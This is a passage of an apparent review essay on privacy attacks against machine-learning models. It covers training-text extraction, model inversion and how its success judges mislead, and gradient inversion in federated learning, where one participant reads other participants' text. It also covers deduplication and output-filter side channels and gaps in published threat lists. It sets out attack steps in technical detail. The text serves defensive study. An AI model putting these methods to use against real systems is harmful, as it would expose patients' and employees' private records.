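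Five words is far below the usual minimum of about 37 words. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" can easily occur by chance, especially when the researchers generate about 100 times as much text as the book contains. Out of 243 combinations of book and model, Cooper found 24 with coverage of 20 to 51 per cent in which no output matched its own excerpt for more than 20 words.

The summaries may also reveal the text. They are about half as long as the excerpts and keep the names and the order of events. Liu and colleagues discard any five-word run that also appears in the prompt, but a model could still rebuild a phrase from words scattered through the summary. In Cooper's hypothetical example, the summary mentions a hobbit named Frodo, a companion named Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh. A capable model could then write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorised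 anything.

Cooper would prefer to check the results by running the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained, which Liu and colleagues did not do. Their closest substitute was fine-tuning on machine-written stories, which raised GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* from 6.3 to 19.4 per cent, while the longest exact passage stayed at 18 words. Coverage of 19 per cent can therefore occur with almost no extraction, so a similar score in another test doesn't show that a model has memorised a fifth of a book.

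The remaining objection is cost, which Cooper estimates at about $11,500 for the GPT-4o outputs alone. The attacker would also need a copy of the book to write the summaries and order the fragments, which undermines Liu and colleagues' suggestion that the outputs could replace the original.

The paper by Liu and colleagues now includes some of the information Cooper found missing. In the Murakami tests, 77 per cent of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6 per cent were in matches of 50 words or more. Average coverage was 49 per cent, so roughly 3 per cent of a book was in these long passages. Some books were very different. For example, GPT-4o reproduced 69 per cent of *Coraline* in passages of at least 50 words.

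They also scored books against the models' outputs for unrelated books, and found an average coverage of 11 per cent. Chance matches therefore explain some of the 49 per cent but probably not most of it. This control can't detect wording that leaked from a book's own summaries, because the unrelated outputs were based on summaries of a different book. Liu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how closely a summary resembled its excerpt and the length of the longest exact match the model produced. This is good evidence that the summaries don't explain the long passages, but it doesn't show where the short matches came from.

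The agreement between the three models has the same weakness. All three received the same summaries, so a book with plain wording or revealing summaries could score highly on every model even if none had memorised it. The study gives good evidence that fine-tuning on one author can make a model reproduce long passages by another, but its coverage percentages should not be used as extraction rates in a threat model.

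### Telling memorisation from prediction

Every extraction test has to rule out text that a good model could have predicted without seeing it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing training passages with similar ones that the model cannot have seen. Given the start of a Wikipedia passage from its training data, OLMo 2 32B wrote the next ten tokens correctly 7.5 per cent of the time. For articles written after its training, the figure was about 1.8 per cent. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore predictable text.

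They turn this comparison into a statistical test. Each passage gets a score, such as its generation probability, and researchers count how many of N unseen passages score at least as high:

p-value = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If researchers have 999 unseen passages and accept a 1 per cent false positive rate, they can call a passage memorised only if at most nine of the unseen passages match or beat its score.

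The test also works with prompts that tell a model to repeat a sentence, which Carlini and colleagues had to exclude. With these prompts, unseen sentences score just as high as training sentences, so nothing counts as memorised. The test's weakness is that the unseen passages must closely resemble the training passages. A hospital could use notes written after the model's training, provided they came from the same wards and followed the same templates.

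### What extraction misses

This kind of comparison can reveal memorised text that nobody could extract in practice. Cooper and colleagues compared books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with books it had not seen, and found that the minimum probability for a 50-token passage to count as memorised was between 10^−27 and 10^−21. A passage with a probability of 10^−20 would count, but an attacker would need about 10^20 samples on average to see it once. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage extractable only if the model has memorised it and would almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of queries.

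Tests that use greedy decoding, exact matching or short openings also miss text that an attacker could realistically get. The OLMo 2 results show this for greedy decoding and exact matching. For short openings, Cooper and colleagues found about 12.5 per cent coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token openings, but nearly 80 per cent with 800-token openings. Someone who already has most of a patient's file may therefore be able to extract the rest, even if the hospital's tests with short openings found nothing.

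*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes discoverable extraction as a loose upper bound on what an attacker could recover. That was partly reasonable, because few attackers know the exact opening of a training document, but newer results show that sampling can recover much more than the standard greedy test. Lemley and Cooper treat a successful extraction as evidence of memorisation and a failed one as inconclusive. They cite estimates that language models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of their training sequences, a range too wide to give an analyst much guidance about any particular model.

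Nearly all these figures come from models that generate text from left to right. Diffusion language models start with blanks and fill them in over several steps. Luo and colleagues found that diffusion models leaked substantially less personal information than left-to-right models in comparable tests, but leaked more as the number of steps increased. A company that added steps to get better answers could therefore also increase its risk of extraction.

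### Famous books and ordinary text

Llama 3.1 70B has memorised essentially all of *1984*, but Cooper and colleagues extracted only about 0.6 per cent of random Books3 passages from the same model. This average does not show that the model has memorised a few books almost completely, and results for those books are a poor guide to the rest of the collection.

The selection of books makes this gap easy to overlook. Half of the 200 books were chosen deliberately, and Ahmed and colleagues mostly used titles they already expected to work. Popular books also tend to appear online more often, in full or in quotations. Liu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.70 between their coverage measure and the number of reader ratings a book had on Goodreads. The coverage measure has the problems Cooper describes, but the positive correlation is consistent with the earlier finding that repetition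 increases extraction.

A patient's record is unlikely to have thousands of copies online, so extraction rates for famous novels probably overstate the risk to it. But a low average rate doesn't protect any particular patient, because the hospital's model could have memorised a few records completely. This would be more likely for a record that staff had copied into many letters and reports.

How much training data a model reproduces depends as much on the choice of prompt as on the choice of text. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested what three models with public training data reproduce when nobody is trying to extract anything, and checked every output against that data. Some prompts were the first 50 tokens of a training document, as in an attack. Others did not appear in the training data and were either everyday sentences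 or sentences on similar subjects to that data.

When the prompts were openings from the training data, 0.14 to 0.52 per cent of outputs were at least 50 tokens long and copied entirely from a training document. For the ordinary sentences, the figure was at most 0.03 per cent. In three of the four combinations of model and training data, the models reproduced about as much training text, or more, with no prompt or a single common word as they did under attack. Most of this text, such as software licences, code and templates, occurs many times in the training data.

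An employee who asks the personnel chatbot an everyday question is therefore probably much less likely to receive a long piece of someone's record than an attacker who knows how the record begins. But these tests counted long copied passages, so they don't show how often the chatbot would reveal a colleague's salary, which is only a few tokens long.

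## How well does model inversion work, and are its success rates reliable?

Researchers can check an extracted passage word for word against the training data, but a reconstructed face is seldom a copy of any one photograph, so they need a judge to decide whether it looks like the right person. The measured success rate depends heavily on the choice of judge. One attack on a face classifier succeeded 91 per cent of the time according to the usual judge, but only 28 per cent according to another.

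### From drug doses to image generators

Fredrikson and colleagues published their warfarin attack in 2014 and their face attack in 2015. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, write the attribute attack as a formula for models that predict a category. The attacker picks the missing value t with the highest product:

Pr(t) × Pr(model predicts y′ | true outcome is y)

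Pr(t) is how common the value t is, and y′ is the model's prediction when the attacker fills in t. The second factor is how often the model predicts y′ for people whose true outcome is y. The formula treats attributes as unrelated. When they are related, as age and illness usually are, Pr(t) should be replaced by the probability of t given the person's other attributes.

An attacker can't try every possible face, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Almost all combinations of those numbers look like noise, so an attacker who changes pixels to raise the classifier's confidence can end up with a meaningless pattern that gets a high score.

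Newer attacks avoid most of these patterns by searching the space of an image generator, a network G that turns a list of numbers w into a realistic picture. The attacker looks for the w that minimises:

−log P(y | G(w)) + λ L(w)

- G(w) is the picture that the generator makes from w.
- P(y | G(w)) is the probability that the target classifier gives to person y for that picture. Its negative logarithm is zero when the probability is one and grows as the probability falls, so minimising it maximises the probability.
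- L(w) is a realism term, which penalises pictures that do not resemble the public photographs the generator learned from.
- λ sets how much realism counts against the classifier's confidence.

The attacker starts with a random w, generates the picture, uses gradients to adjust w to lower the total, and repeats. This normally requires white-box access, because the gradients pass through the classifier as well as the generator. Some attacks need only the predicted label, and others use the explanations that a service returns with its decisions.

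Attackers can train a generator with help from the target classifier, as in the KEDMI attack, or use a ready-made one, as in the Plug & Play Attack (PPA). Either way, the generator has learned what faces look like in general and supplies skin, hair and lighting that the classifier may have no information about, so a sharp, lifelike result is not evidence that its details came from the training photographs.

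### Could the attacker have guessed without the model?

*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) objected that the warfarin attacker might have inferred the genetic marker without the model, because the patient's real dose, which the attacker already knows, is strongly correlated with the marker.

Comparing the attack with imputation, the standard statistical method for filling in missing values, answers this objection. An analyst trains an imputation model on records of similar people and gives it the same facts about each target that the attacker has, but no access to the attacked model. For warfarin, those facts would include the dose. Only the attack's improvement over this baseline can come from access to the model.

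Jayaraman and Evans compared attacks with imputation and with always guessing the most common value, using census data and Texas hospital records. For race in the census data, guessing the most common value was right 78 per cent of the time, imputation 82 per cent and the best black-box attack 83 per cent. Two attacks that ignored the frequency of each value were right only 6 per cent of the time.

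Each method also picked the 100 hospital patients it ranked as most likely to be Hispanic. The table shows how many picks were correct for each number of similar records the attacker already had.

| Records the attacker had | Imputation | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

With 5,000 records, the three methods differ by less than the variation between runs. With 50 records, an attacker who can see inside the model does twice as well as one with no access to the model. This white-box attack looks for neurons whose activity correlates with the sensitive value.

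Such an attacker may still be learning about the population rather than about individual training records. Jayaraman and Evans found that most attribute attacks work equally well on people outside the training data, although Fredrikson and colleagues' decision trees did leak more about people in the training set. The hospital therefore needs to compare the attack with imputation, to see whether releasing the model helps an attacker at all, and with an attack on patients outside the training set, to see whether a patient's participation added to the risk.

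### Faces that fool the judge

Researchers usually evaluate a reconstructed face with a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs to recognise the same people. The attack counts as a success if this classifier identifies the target. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* that an image optimised to score highly on one classifier will often score highly on a similar one, whether or not it looks like the target.

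They re-examined 27 combinations of attack, target model, dataset and defence, mostly involving faces. They showed Gemini 2.0, Google's general-purpose AI model, each reconstruction beside four real photographs of the target and asked whether it was the same person. In the table, FaceScrub and CelebA are collections of celebrity photographs, FFHQ contains portraits of ordinary people, and MetFaces contains faces from works of art.

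| Attack | Private photographs | Generator's training pictures | Success, usual judge | Success, Gemini | False positive rate of usual judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.4% | 28.4% | 90.1% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.9% | 34.5% | 94.6% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% | 99.5% |
| LOMMA | CelebA | CelebA | 90.1% | 79.9% | 90.7% |
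| KEDMI | CelebA | FFHQ | 42.5% | 38.1% | 41.3% |

The false positive rate is the share of non-matching pictures that the usual judge accepted, not the share of its reported successes that were false. In the PPA row, 71.6 per cent of the pictures did not match, and the judge accepted 90.1 per cent of those. These false positives made up 64.5 per cent of all the pictures and about 71 per cent of the judge's reported successes.

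The judge's score also says very little about how many pictures match. It accepted 94.6 per cent of the matching pictures in this row. If r is the share of pictures that match and the judge's two acceptance rates stay the same, its score is:

0.946r + 0.901(1 − r) = 0.901 + 0.045r

The judge would give a success rate of about 90 per cent if no reconstruction resembled the target, and about 95 per cent if all of them did. Its false positive rate ranged from 41 to 99 per cent across the 23 undefended combinations. When Gemini was used to evaluate the reconstructions, no attack reached a success rate of 80 per cent.

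To find out why the usual evaluation classifier accepts failed reconstructions, Ho and colleagues gave it real photographs of strangers, each paired with a random name from FaceScrub. It accepted fewer than 1 per cent of these as matches, compared with 89 per cent of the PPA reconstructions that did not match their targets. They conclude that many reconstructions contain adversarial features, which are patterns that lead classifiers to identify the target even though people don't see the resemblance. The comparison probably overstates the effect, because a failed reconstruction may still share the target's sex, age or hair colour, while a random stranger often will not. Photographs of lookalikes would be a fairer control.

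Gemini also makes mistakes. Four people independently labelled 300 reconstructions, and Ho and colleagues kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Against these labels, the usual judge had a false positive rate of 43.7 per cent and Gemini had one of 15.1 per cent, although another table in the paper gives 22.9 per cent for Gemini. The human labels confirm that the usual judge accepts too many reconstructions, and suggest that the rates above 90 per cent, which are based on Gemini's answers, are a poor guide to the average attack.

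### Attacks that stop too early

A success rate can also be too low because the attack searched badly. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) kept the target models and the generator the same and changed only two settings of PPA, making its initial steps ten times larger and replacing the formula that pushes up the target's probability.

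The formula matters because some defences make the search stall. With a plain −log p, where p is the target's probability, the gradient that pushes up the target's score is proportional to 1 − p, so it fades as the classifier becomes confident. PPA's standard formula avoids this problem but can get stuck on defended models before p is high. The variant that usually worked best gives a small negative weight to everyone except the target, which changes the gradient to about 1.05 − p. It is still about 0.05 at p = 1, so the search can keep improving the picture.

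The table shows results on FaceScrub for one type of target model. The results in the last column come from a different judge, which Smith and colleagues trained to resist adversarial features.

| Defence or training method | Standard attack, usual judge | Best attack, usual judge | Standard attack, resistant judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 96.9% | 46.3% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% | 49.4% |
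| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 13.1% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 23.2% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% | 6.9% |
| Adversarial training | 43.0% | 63.2% | 90.1% |

Switching from the standard attack to the stronger one raised measured leakage by a factor of between 1.16 (for BiDO) and 6.59 (for NegLS, which deliberately suppresses the gradients attackers use). The model defended by Trap-MID leaked more under the stronger attack than the undefended model did under the standard one. A developer who tested only the standard attack would have thought that Trap-MID halved the leakage.

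The range excludes one model that researchers had deliberately made easy to fool, whose rate stayed at 5.8 per cent. The effect also depends on the data. On CelebA, the rate for NegLS rose only from 34.0 to 35.9 per cent.

### Rates that are too high and too low

Ho and colleagues re-evaluated the same images with a different method. Smith and colleagues tested a different attack, using the usual evaluation method for their main result. Their findings can both be right, because a published success rate can count faces that do not look like the target and also miss faces that a better search would have found.

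The resistant judge helps connect the two studies. Smith and colleagues trained it adversarially, using inputs with small changes designed to fool it, so that it relies more on features people can see. For the undefended model, it accepted 46 per cent of the pictures, compared with 82 per cent for the usual judge. This is consistent with Ho and colleagues' finding that the usual judge accepts too many pictures. For a target model that was also adversarially trained, the usual judge accepted 43 per cent of the pictures and the resistant judge accepted 90 per cent of the same pictures.

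The two judges probably disagree because reconstructions inherit the features the target model relies on. An ordinary classifier relies partly on patterns that people can't see, and an ordinary judge responds to the same patterns. An adversarially trained classifier gives the attacker more visible facial structure, which the ordinary judge underweights. Smith and colleagues treat neither judge as the truth, so the gap between the two success rates measures how much the rate depends on the judge.

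The factor of 6.59 also comes from the usual evaluation network, so it does not mean that 6.59 times as many people would be recognisable. A separate face recognition network provides some independent support for a real increase. For NegLS, the average distance it measured between the reconstructions and the private photographs fell from 1.217 to 0.796, slightly lower than the standard attack achieved against the undefended model. But this measure also relies on a neural network, and the best test would be to show people the stronger attack's pictures beside photographs of the targets.

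Defences are hard to rank for the same reason. Ho and colleagues compared two defences, TL and TTS, on one type of model. The usual judge accepted 34 per cent of reconstructions with TL and 43 per cent with TTS, which makes TL look better. With Gemini as the judge, the figures were 25 and 18 per cent, so TTS was better. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which proposes a new defence, still measures attack success with the usual kind of judge, alongside distances to the private photographs.

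Smith and colleagues found that models that resist adversarial changes to their inputs tend to leak more recognisable faces, a pattern that may be more useful to developers than any single success rate. They fitted this relationship on undefended models and three defences, then used it to predict leakage for defences and training methods they had left out. It explained about 74 per cent of the variation (a pseudo-R² of 0.740) with the stronger attacks and the resistant judge. A hospital that uses adversarial training to make its scan classifier more reliable should therefore test it for inversion again. A low success rate would still show only that the attacks the hospital tried had failed, unless the rate came with a formal bound on reconstruction.

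### A person's appearance and a particular photograph

As Cavallaro and De Cristofaro's objection implies, a picture typical of a class can harm someone when the class is that person's face, but may reveal nothing private when the class is a disease. Patients whose scans were used to train a classifier are at risk only if an attacker can reconstruct an individual scan.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks*, using classifiers trained on about 51,000 photographs of 1,000 people. On one classifier, PPA succeeded 97.7 per cent of the time according to the usual kind of judge, but its coverage, the share of training photographs with a close reconstruction, was only 32 per cent. On the other three, success ranged from 54 to 86 per cent and coverage from 30 to 32 per cent. The attack mostly recovered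 each person's general appearance rather than individual photographs.

Common measures overlook this because they start from the reconstructions. An attack that produced the same accurate portrait of someone fifty times would get a perfect score. Li and colleagues start from the training photographs instead. They assign each reconstruction to the training photograph nearest to it and record the distance d. In the version of their score that considers the best reconstruction, each training photograph gets:

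1 / (smallest d + c)

The constant c keeps a photograph's score from becoming extremely large when d is close to zero. A photograph with no reconstruction assigned to it gets zero, and the attack's score is the average over all photographs. Repeating a portrait no longer helps, because the other photographs of that person still get zero.

Most photographs had no reconstruction assigned to them, and these tended to be more complex than the rest. That doesn't make them safe, because when Li and colleagues improved the generator, coverage on the first classifier rose to 39 per cent while success stayed at 97.7 per cent. An assigned reconstruction doesn't prove a leak either, because the nearest of 51,000 photographs may still be quite different from it. The score is better for finding the records that most need protection than for declaring any of them safe.

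### Reconstructing text from training updates

Gradient inversion of text has a much clearer test of success, because one can check whether a recovered sentence exactly matches the original. It is unclear how often the conditions for an attack occur in practice.

In federated learning, participants share model updates, such as gradients, instead of data. The first attacks, from 2019, started with random data x and adjusted it to minimise ‖∇L(x) − g‖², the squared difference between the gradient x produces and the observed gradient g. This works better for images than for text, because pixel values, unlike words, can be adjusted gradually. *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* (2022) therefore identified the words in an update first and then arranged them into sentences, using batches of up to 128 sentences. *DAGER* (2024) was the first attack to recover whole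 batches of text exactly. It fails once the number of tokens in a batch roughly reaches the model's hidden dimension, which is the number of values the model uses to represent each token.

In all these attacks, the attacker is the server that combines the updates, and it sees each participant's update separately. An ordinary participant sees only the combined result, which seemed to offer some protection. In November 2026, a Russian news report by Antipov (2026) described *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) under the headline *80% чужих текстов удалось прочитать без доступа к оригиналам* (80 per cent of other people's texts could be read without access to the originals).

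Their attacker is a participant who follows the rules but is curious about the others' data. The attack has five steps:

1. Compare the model's weights before and after a training round to get the average gradient G. With c participants, the average for everyone else is (cG − own gradient) / (c − 1).
2. List the tokens in the others' text. In many models, the table of input tokens has a non-zero gradient only in the rows for tokens that occurred.
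3. Build candidate sentences from these tokens, using the gradient of the output layer as evidence of which token followed which opening, and the model's own probabilities to favour fluent text.
4. Check each candidate. If a sentence was in the data, the gradients for its various tokens should all appear in the average at about the same scale.
5. Subtract the gradients of the confirmed sentences and start again with what remains.

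For the check, the attacker calculates the gradient g that the candidate would produce for one of its tokens and compares it with the observed gradient r for that token. The best-fitting scale is:

β = (g · r) / ‖g‖²

A candidate passes only if at least three of its tokens fit well and have similar values of β, and one of them is near the end of the sentence. An attacker who inverts a face classifier has no comparable way to tell a good result from a bad one.

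In one test, four participants contributed 32 short film-review sentences each. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences, and subtracting them exposed another 49 over seven further passes. All 100 were exact. The 80 per cent in the headline is the best result for updates that combined more tokens than the model's hidden dimension, in this case up to four times as many. It depends on several conditions:

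- The participants fine-tune all the model's weights, and the server takes a plain or size-weighted average of their gradients.
- The model has a parallel-residual design, in which two parts of each layer work side by side. Pythia and GPT-J do. On GPT-2, which does not, a reduced version of the attack accepted 57 sentences across all tests, and only 38 were exact.
- The sentences are short, 8 or 16 tokens in most tests. With 32 sentences in total, recovery was complete up to 48 tokens per sentence and dropped sharply at 96. By then a third of the sentences that passed the check were wrong, so the paper's claim of 100 per cent precision does not hold for longer text.
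- The update does not combine too much text. Recovery approaches zero in the largest tests, which had up to 65,536 tokens.
- Nobody adds noise. Every amount of noise that Shrikanth and colleagues tried reduced exact recovery to zero, whereas clipping (limiting the size of gradients) had no effect.

The attack also recovered nothing when the server used FedAdam, which largely discards the relative sizes of the numbers in the first update. Shrikanth and colleagues warn that an attack designed for FedAdam might still work, and low inversion rates under a standard attack are hard to trust for the same reason. The paper's comparison with earlier methods, which recovered no sentences exactly, is somewhat harsh. *DAGER* cannot recover the last token of a sentence in this kind of training, so an otherwise perfect result counts as a failure.

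If several subsidiaries trained the personnel chatbot together, their analysts would need to consider each subsidiary, as well as the server, as a possible attacker. Many companies would use LoRA, a less compute-intensive method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The conditions above exclude LoRA, but *MineGrad* (2026) describes an attack by a server that receives LoRA gradients. With very small matrices (rank 4), the attack recovered four tokens from each layer of the model, and all 16 tokens of a text by combining four layers.

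## Which demonstrated attacks did the threat lists contain, and which did they miss?

Published threat lists contain most of the well-known attacks on training data, but usually only after researchers had demonstrated them. Attacks that got their own entry were added two to four years after they were demonstrated. The lists cover leaks from the components around a model less well, including some components that engineers add to protect privacy.

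The table draws mainly on three lists. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* for Microsoft's security design reviews. MITRE keeps updating *ATLAS*, and Liao and colleagues published their version of LINDDUN in 2026. Other lists may have included an attack before these three did, and some academic surveys did. One from 2016 discussed the warfarin attack.

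| Route to the data | Demonstrated | Listed | Would the entry have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting a face classifier through its confidence scores | 2015 | Marshall and colleagues, 2019 | Yes, and the proposed limits would hinder an outsider |
| Membership inference | 2017 | Marshall and colleagues, 2019 | Yes, but the entry leaves the response to privacy staff |
| Extracting training text from a large language model | 2020 | *ATLAS*, 2023 | Yes. A broad question in the 2019 guidance also covers it, but the remedies there fit poorly |
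| Reconstructing someone's input from an explanation | 2021 | Only a broad question in the 2019 guidance | Partly |
| Poisoning training data to expose other people's records | 2022 | Marshall and colleagues, 2019, but only as a threat to the model's results | Probably not |
| Exploiting deduplication or output filters | 2023 | Not among the six attacker models of Liao and colleagues, 2026 | No |
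| Fine-tuning a model to recover its earlier training data | 2024 | Liao and colleagues, 2026 | Yes, though without a specific remedy |
| Recovering data after unlearning | 2024 | Liao and colleagues, 2026, as a difficulty with erasing data | Partly |

### Microsoft's guidance from 2019

Marshall and colleagues describe eleven numbered threats and give remedies for most of them. They also list many questions for reviewers to ask about any system that uses machine learning.

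Their entry on model inversion cites the paper by Fredrikson and colleagues and describes the method it used on faces, which searches for the input with the highest confidence score. The proposed remedies are strong access control, a limit on the number of queries, checks that reject malformed inputs, and answers that contain no more information than users need.

These remedies suit a classifier that outsiders can only query. A crude attack that separately tests each of the roughly 150,000 numbers in a small colour image would need about 150,000 queries for one round of adjustments. A limit of 100 queries a day would make this attack impractical, because one round would take about four years. The limit would not stop someone who had stolen the weights, but a separate entry on model stealing includes a warning that an attacker can invert a copied model. An analyst who read both entries could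 work out that an attacker might steal the model first and then invert it.

The same remedies offer much less protection for a hospital's language model. If the model has a 1 per cent chance of completing a patient's record each time someone supplies the opening, the chance of at least one success from 100 queries in a day is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Input checks wouldn't help, because the model should accept the opening of a patient's note. The hospital also can't reduce the output to a label, because its staff need whole sentences.

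The description of inversion could also mislead an analyst. A chat service normally shows no confidence scores, so the analyst might conclude that the training data was safe.

The review questions are better on this point. One is "Can your model output sensitive data?", and another is whether someone could disclose training data through any of the ways of querying the model. Either should lead a reviewer to consider extraction. The questions came a year before Carlini and colleagues extracted text from GPT-2, but the risk was already partly known. The guidance also has an entry on malicious providers, whose algorithms had let researchers reconstruct faces and texts from a trained model.

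For that threat, Marshall and colleagues suggest homomorphic encryption, which lets a provider compute on data without being able to read it. This could protect records that a company sends away for training, but not records it uses to fine-tune a supplier's backdoored model on its own computers, because the supplier could later recover those records by querying the finished model.

Marshall and colleagues call membership inference "a privacy issue, not a security issue" because it does not disclose the training data itself. They still include it and recommend differential privacy, but they give it no severity rating. They rate model inversion "important" by default and "critical" if it exposes personal data. The distinction between privacy and security is hard to defend for a model trained only on patients with one illness, where membership reveals the diagnosis. It does no harm if privacy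 staff handle membership inference, but in a hospital that holds only a security review, nobody could end up responsible for it.

The entry's example adds to the confusion because it describes researchers predicting a patient's main medical procedure from details such as age, gender and hospital. This is at most attribute inference, and would not show whether the patient's record was in the training set.

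### OWASP's advice to ignore inversion

In an early version of its AI Exchange, OWASP told owners of generative models to ignore model inversion and rated inversion and membership inference as "low to zero risks for GenAI". The page is undated, but it refers to British and American guidelines that appeared in November 2023, about three years after the GPT-2 attack.

OWASP defined inversion narrowly, as optimising an input to raise the model's confidence, so the advice is less careless than it looks. It listed the output of sensitive training data as a separate threat and considered it more likely to be a high risk for generative models. That entry covers both deliberate attacks and accidental leaks in normal use. OWASP also warned that a generative model does not preserve restrictions on who may see which training data, which is the problem with the personnel chatbot.

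An owner who read the whole page would therefore still have considered extraction. The shortcut is risky because OWASP gave "data reconstruction" as another name for inversion. A team following the advice could also dismiss the reconstruction of text from gradients, which researchers had already achieved by then. This would be a serious omission if several subsidiaries fine-tuned the personnel chatbot together.

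The low rating for membership inference is also too general. It may be fair for a single web page among billions, but not for a chatbot fine-tuned on a small set of personnel or patient records. Liao and colleagues surveyed a 2024 membership attack designed for fine-tuned language models.

Such advice can also reach people through tools that reuse it. ThreatFinderAI, for example, retrieves threats from the AI Exchange, and a beginner who uses it has little reason to suspect that a threat is missing.

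### Husky AI and a deliberate omission

An attack can also be missing from a threat list because an analyst knew about it and decided that it could wait. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a 2020 security blog post, describes a threat-modelling exercise on Husky AI, a home-made classifier that recognises pictures of huskies.

The author drew the system in Microsoft's threat modelling tool, which generated 96 threats, many of them repetitive. After brainstorming with STRIDE, the author chose nine machine-learning threats to turn into attacks. Three involve finding images that the model gets wrong, and the others include reading or altering the model file, tampering with the training images, and planting malicious code in the software. The author left model inversion and membership inference for "a later point", perhaps after upgrading the classifier to handle more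 categories.

That was a sensible choice, because the training images came from a public search engine and inversion would at best have produced a picture of a typical husky. The author was unconcerned about model theft and would have published the model if it had not exceeded a file size limit.

The exercise would be a poor template for a hospital, where a stolen model might contain patients' records. Anyone who reuses a threat list needs to know why it omits some threats. The author recorded that the images came from a public source and that the model had little value, so a hospital could see that neither reason applied to its own system.

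### Leaks through deduplication

Threat lists usually treat the model as the source of leaks. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) attacked the components around the model. These components often process one person's data differently depending on someone else's, and an attacker can observe the result.

Deduplication, which removes repeated records before training, is a good example. Developers use it partly for privacy, because models are much more likely to memorise repeated data. Some systems delete every copy of a duplicated record, including the original. An attacker who can contribute training data can exploit this in three steps:

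1. Add a copy of the target record with a wrong label.
2. Wait until the developer has deduplicated the data and trained the model.
3. Check whether the model has learned the wrong label. If it hasn't, the system probably deleted the copy, which means that the target record was there too.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on a standard image collection. Their attack identified 98 per cent of the targets that were in the training data, at a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent. The earlier poisoning attack by Tramèr and colleagues also added one image per target, but without deduplication it identified 4 per cent at the same false-alarm rate.

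If the system keeps one copy of each duplicated record, the success rate falls to 41 per cent, because the attacker's copy is sometimes the one that survives. The attacker can do better against systems that also remove near-duplicates. These systems convert each image into a list of numbers and delete images whose similarity reaches a threshold. The attacker makes several images that each count as duplicates of the target but not of one another.

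Suppose that the target's list is (1, 0, 0, …). The attacker's images could have these lists:

image 1 = (α, √(1 − α²), 0, …)

image 2 = (α, 0, √(1 − α²), …)

The similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries. Each of the attacker's images has a similarity of α to the target, but only α² to each of the others. With the common threshold of 0.9, these values are 0.9 and 0.81, so the system removes nearly all of the attacker's images if the target is present and none if it is absent. With eight such images, the attack identified 90 per cent of the targets at the same false-alarm rate.

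Debenedetti and colleagues also describe a version for text that infers a missing detail, such as a medical condition in a form whose other wording the attacker knows. It could apply to hospital notes that follow a template, but only if the attacker can add text to the training data.

Microsoft's guidance lists data poisoning, but describes attackers who want the model to give wrong results. Its remedies include looking for unusual training data, which might miss a single copy of an ordinary record. Some defences against poisoning also leak private information. In federated learning, FoolsGold gives less weight to participants who send suspiciously similar updates. An attacker can therefore imitate a particular participant and infer that the participant is taking part if the attacker's own influence disappears. In a small test with five ordinary participants, this inference was 85 per cent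 accurate, compared with 67.5 per cent for a strong attack that did not exploit the defence.

Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication because the risk from memorised duplicates is greater, and their attack requires someone to tamper with the data. But a threat model should treat deduplication as a component with its own risks.

### Leaks through output filters

A filter that stops a model from repeating its training data can leak information about that data in a similar way, because it has to compare the model's answers with the data to know what to block. An attacker can guess that a piece of text is in the training data and try to get the model to write it. If the text appears, the guess was wrong. If the filter reliably blocks the text but allows slightly different versions, the guess was probably right.

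Debenedetti and colleagues used this method to work out the cut-off date of the training data behind GitHub Copilot, a commercial programming assistant. They also recovered private cryptographic keys from the training set of a public language model. This attack doesn't require the model to have memorised the keys, but the attacker must know the text that came before each one.

This changes the hospital's attack tree, where reducing memorisation brought the total risk down to 0.03. If the hospital also added a filter that checked answers against the patient notes, that filter would open an attack route that doesn't need memorisation. The filter might still be worth having, but the 0.03 figure would no longer be correct.

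An updated version of the hospital's data flow diagram would show the change as a new arrow from the patient notes to the filter. Analysts who stop after drawing the diagram once and choosing their defences will not examine that arrow.

Other components can also leak data. Developers build a language model's vocabulary of tokens from training data, and GPT-2's vocabulary contains the usernames of Reddit users. Filters that look for suspicious patterns across many users' queries can reveal what other people have asked. Those queries may never have been in the training set, so protecting the training data would not prevent this leak.

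Liao and colleagues cite the side-channel paper, but only to support a different threat, in which a compromised model inside an application reads the user's files. None of their six attacker models describes an outsider who exploits a filter or deduplication, so the attack has no entry even though their literature search found the paper.

### Leaks through explanations

Some services explain their predictions, for example by showing which parts of a scan influenced a diagnosis. In their 2026 review, Oksuz and colleagues examined 25 studies of attacks that exploit such explanations, and found five ways in which an attacker can get one:

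- The service returns it in answer to the attacker's own query.
- The attacker works it out from the model's predictions, or from a substitute model.
- The attacker obtains a report that the service produced for someone else.
- The attacker has privileged access to the model or its training.
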